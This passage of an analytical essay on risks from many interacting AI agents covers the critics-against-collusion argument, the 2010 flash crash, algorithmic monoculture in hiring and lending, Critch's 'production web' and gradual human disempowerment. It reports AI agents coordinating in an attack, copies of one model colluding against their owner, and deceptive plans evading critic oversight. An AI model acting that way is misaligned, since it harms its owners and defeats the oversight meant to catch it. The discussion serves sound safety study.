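Hundreds of agents worked towards the same end for days, although nobody had told them to cooperate. This is strong evidence that separate agents can act together without a central controller. It is weaker evidence about markets, because these agents came from one developer, were taking the same kind of test and had little reason to compete, unlike two lenders' agents seeking the same customer. Several hundred of the agents that used the message board stayed out of the attack, so even this group did not behave entirely as one actor.

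### Rival roles and copies of one model

Drexler argued in his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that people can make collusion among AI systems difficult by using many systems with different abilities, knowledge and roles. A system that proposed a deceptive plan would need all of its critics to keep quiet, because a single honest report could expose the plan.

Suppose each critic has a 20 percent chance of reporting a hidden flaw. If *n* critics are independent, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.8ⁿ, which is 33 percent for five critics and about 1 percent for twenty. But if the twenty are copies that always react in the same way, the chance is 80 percent, the same as for one critic. With five copies each of four independent models, it is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Adding more copies of those models does not lower it, and firms that rent from the same few suppliers may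 have trouble finding a fifth or sixth model that is really different.

In practice, copies of one model don't behave exactly alike, since they may have different instructions, information and tools. These differences can be useful. When Claude translated Bun, some copies found faults in code that others had written. Giving copies opposing roles can therefore catch ordinary mistakes, but it is less reliable against a blind spot or tendency that they all acquired in training. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies of one model may be less likely to pursue conflicting goals. That helps when the group is doing what its owner wants, but it also makes it easier for the group to work against the owner.

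The pricing experiments show another limit to Drexler's reply. Calvano's programs already had rival roles, since each one earned only its own firm's profit. They still kept prices high, because sellers all benefit from high prices and customers had no part in setting them. Rivalry prevents collusion only if someone gains by breaking it. A new seller might gain by charging less, or an online marketplace could send more customers to whichever seller cuts its price first. Likewise, a critic needs a reward for exposing the proposer that is larger than anything it could gain by staying silent.

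Drexler's argument is stronger as advice to designers than as a forecast about markets. A firm that builds its own system can choose different models, limit what they remember and reward them for finding faults. In an open market, thousands of firms choose their agents separately, and many may pick the same model because it is the best or the cheapest.

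## Is an AI economy without a central agent safer?

If thousands of firms choose their AI separately, the economy has no single system that could take it over. But it could still be unsafe, even if none of its systems has dangerous goals.

Spreading work across separate agents removes some dangers. Suppose twenty lenders of equal size each run their own software. If one lender's agent starts approving loans that people cannot repay, the error directly affects only a twentieth of the market. Borrowers can go elsewhere, and a regulator can compare that lender's losses with those of the other nineteen. An attacker would have to break into twenty systems to control all lending. If one agent did all the lending, a mistaken goal would affect every borrower at once, and there would be no other lender to compare it with. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences spread across society to a single chokepoint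 for a similar reason.

These benefits shrink if the twenty lenders rent the same model, or if their agents act together, as the pricing programs and the agents in the July 2026 incident did. But a dispersed system can fail even when its programs have different owners, harmless goals and no tendency to cooperate.

### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4 percent fell another 5 to 6 percent in minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructs this "flash crash". MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

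At 2:32 p.m., with investors worried about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined human traders with programs that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

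High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold many contracts for long, so at 2:41 they began selling too, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program measured only volume, so it sold faster. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, a program following the 9 percent rule sells 4,500 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts around until the volume reaches 100,000, the program sells 9,000, even if no new buyer has appeared. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini lost more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes.

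At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' programs stopped automatically after a large price move so that staff could check for errors. Each stop was sensible on its own, but so many firms withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders to sell at any price met placeholder bids as low as a penny, which firms had posted only because they had to quote some price. Other shares sold for as much as $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the main indices closed about 3 percent down. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 p.m.

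Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The regulators' account drew on an early version of this research, so the two are not fully independent.

According to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), the London trader Navinder Sarao admitted charges that he had contributed to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to deceive other traders. His guilt weakens the claim that the crash was purely accidental, but he did not need a crash to profit from false orders, and the other programs that amplified the fall were not designed to mislead traders.

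### Brakes for a whole market

The regulators and exchanges quickly added a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market, which the crash had not reached. According to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*, the thresholds changed from falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent to falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent.

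In April 2013 the exchanges began replacing the pauses for single shares with "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a price band and pauses trading when a price needs time to adjust. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the rule permanent. The order cites evidence that the bands reduced extreme temporary price swings, and that more than 90 percent of the episodes in which a price hits its band end within five seconds. After a turbulent day in August 2015, the exchanges had to change how shares reopen to prevent repeated pauses. The SEC also acknowledged that narrow bands can delay justified price changes.

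Safeguards inside each firm made the second half of the crash worse because they removed buyers all at once. The five-second pause worked better because all E-Mini trading went through one exchange, so everybody stopped together. A dispersed market became safer when it adopted common rules and a shared way to halt trading.

Many markets would be harder to stop than an exchange, which can pause trading and cancel trades. Suppose each lender's software stops making loans when that lender's missed payments rise above 5 percent. Borrowers who had planned to replace an old loan with a new one then miss payments too, which pushes more lenders over the threshold. A pause would not help a borrower whose rent is due, and an exchange could not cancel her eviction afterwards as it can cancel a trade.

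### Better advice for each firm, worse choices for all

Firms that use the same model can make worse decisions even without a failure that hits them all at once, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Researchers call reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that each firm can gain by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people on average if neither adopted it.

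The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. And the firm that hires second must do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking.

Suppose three people apply and one is outstanding. A recruiter ranks her first 50 percent of the time, second 25 percent and last 25 percent. The algorithm ranks her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The other two applicants are equally good, so chance decides their order.

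If both firms use recruiters, the first firm hires her half the time. If it doesn't, the second firm hires her when its recruiter ranked her first, or ranked her second behind the person the first firm hired, which has a probability of 0.5 + 0.25/2 = 0.625. One of the firms therefore hires her with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list and get her 80 percent of the time.

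The table gives one firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

The algorithm improves a firm's chances whether or not the other firm uses it, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40 percent chance, instead of the 40.6 percent it would have if neither used it. The two firms' chances add up to the highest total, 85 percent, when only one uses the algorithm, but neither firm wants to be the one without it.

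The loss in this example is small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a version of the model with any number of firms and sources of advice, firms choosing for themselves always get at least half of the best possible total. This guarantee requires each source to be at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. A model that systematically ranks good self-employed applicants too low could violate that condition. The guarantee then weakens as the bias gets worse.

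*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a shared algorithm need not have less information than separate recruiters. If it combined everything they knew, it could match or beat them. Similarly, a company that supplies a model to many lenders might learn from all their loans, if the lenders were willing and allowed to share the data.

A shared model can matter a great deal to rejected applicants even if average decisions are good. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly rejects 10 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject 1 good applicant in 100,000. If they all copy one model's decision, all five reject 1 in 10. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* notes that these failures are hard to notice because they look like agreement. An applicant who complains about the first lender's mistake will hear that four others made the same decision.

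A market can correct some shared errors, since a lender that accepts applicants whom others wrongly reject should profit. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which prices, capacity and ratings respond to the choices of AI agents. The agents' choices are extremely similar at first, but whether they stay that way depends on the market's institutions. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices even when differing would have earned them more, whereas people learned to vary theirs. A lender that wants to find the customers its rivals miss may therefore need to deliberately choose a different model.

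### Competition with nobody at the wheel

People can help a market recover from a crash or fix a biased model if they still have the power to change the rules. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that competition itself could take that power away. "Multipolar" means that there are several powerful parties and none controls the rest.

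In one of his stories, companies adopt software that advises managers and then replaces most of them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that can operate without human-run businesses. They sell people cheap goods, so there is little basis for action under competition law, which focuses on harm to consumers. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and even the companies' boards are unsure what the software is optimizing for. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for basic needs and cannot stop it. The web eventually uses up land, water or air that people need to survive.

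In Critch's second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in his third, the banks automate instead of being bypassed. The result is the same, because competition rewards whichever company automates the next step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example, since different people may lead and anyone who wanders off tends to rejoin. Correcting one company's software would therefore not be enough if another company could take its place. Critch wants developers to make individual systems safe, and he also wants rules that reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

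Besides competition, Critch's story assumes that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training that differ from what people want. The production web therefore has no central agent, but it has many agents with the wrong goals. A fully automated company that reliably served its shareholders could trade just as quickly, but its shareholders would not want it to use up their drinking water.

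Shared resources weaken this reply somewhat. Each company's owners may want clean air and still gain by letting their own factory pollute, as owners did long before AI. Governments have often limited pollution without ending competition, which is some reason for optimism. Critch's argument is most worrying where companies can move to whichever country has the loosest rules, or where regulators can no longer tell what the companies are doing.

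### Institutions that no longer need workers

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could lose influence even if AI improves only in small steps and no system tries to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy things and make laws, and partly because these institutions need people to do the work. An employer must offer wages that workers will accept, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content.

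Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion from workers' wages and $20 billion from companies. If a tenth of the workers strike or emigrate for a year, the government loses $8 billion. After widespread automation, it collects $5 billion from wages and $95 billion from companies. The same protest now costs it $0.5 billion, while a single large AI company could cost it far more by leaving. The government therefore has a strong reason to listen to the company first, even though its goals have not changed.

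Kulveit and co-authors also argue that losses in one area can spread to others. Companies that earn most of the income can spend it on lobbying and media, which may lead to laws that favour further automation. Each step may look reasonable to the people who take it. A hospital that replaces its billing staff saves money, and a ministry that automates its forms responds faster.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, other systems to replace it with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. People would be permanently disempowered only if they lost every realistic way to regain their influence. Evidence that firms are automating jobs is therefore not enough to show that this is happening.

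### Would votes and property be enough?

People would not lose their legal powers just because they had stopped working. Shareholders could still replace directors, voters could replace governments, and courts could order companies to stop. In many democracies, pensioners have political influence even though they do little paid work. But most of them worked for decades, and today's workers expect to retire under the same rules, so it is less clear how well a whole population without economic importance could protect itself.

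Courts and elections also depend on people to carry out decisions. A president who ignores a lost election needs police officers and soldiers to obey him, and they may refuse. If machines did their jobs and obeyed whoever held the passwords, that protection would disappear. So formal control can survive when machines replace people in factories and offices, but it is much weaker when they replace police officers, soldiers and civil servants.

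Ownership protects owners whether or not they work, but it doesn't protect anyone else. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, which could leave shareholders rich and everyone else dependent on taxes and transfers. Even shareholders lose practical control if they can't judge what the software is doing, or if switching it off for a week would bankrupt the company.

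Competition protects people as customers. A lender that treats borrowers badly may lose them to another lender. Borrowers need an income for this protection, but not necessarily a job. If most spending came from automated companies buying from one another, serving households would matter less. Competition also does not fully answer Critch, because it drives the automation in his story. Companies lose business for being worse than their rivals, so competition does not penalize them when they all move in the same harmful direction.

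The argument from history depends most on people remaining economically necessary. Electric motors and automatic telephone exchanges eliminated many jobs without ending human influence, at a time when employers still needed people for other work. In the 1920s, American factories electrified while paying higher wages to workers who had become scarce. That record is reassuring about AI that takes over some tasks, including most of the workflows firms run today, but it provides little evidence about AI that could do nearly all valuable work, including the new jobs.

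Oil-rich states offer a useful but imperfect comparison with an AI economy, because their governments can raise money without taxing much labour. Several provide generous benefits but few political rights, though political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive after a government stops needing its citizens' taxes, although Norway still needed its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers. Laws that spread ownership or require human consent for the use of force would probably be easier to pass while workers can still halt production by striking.
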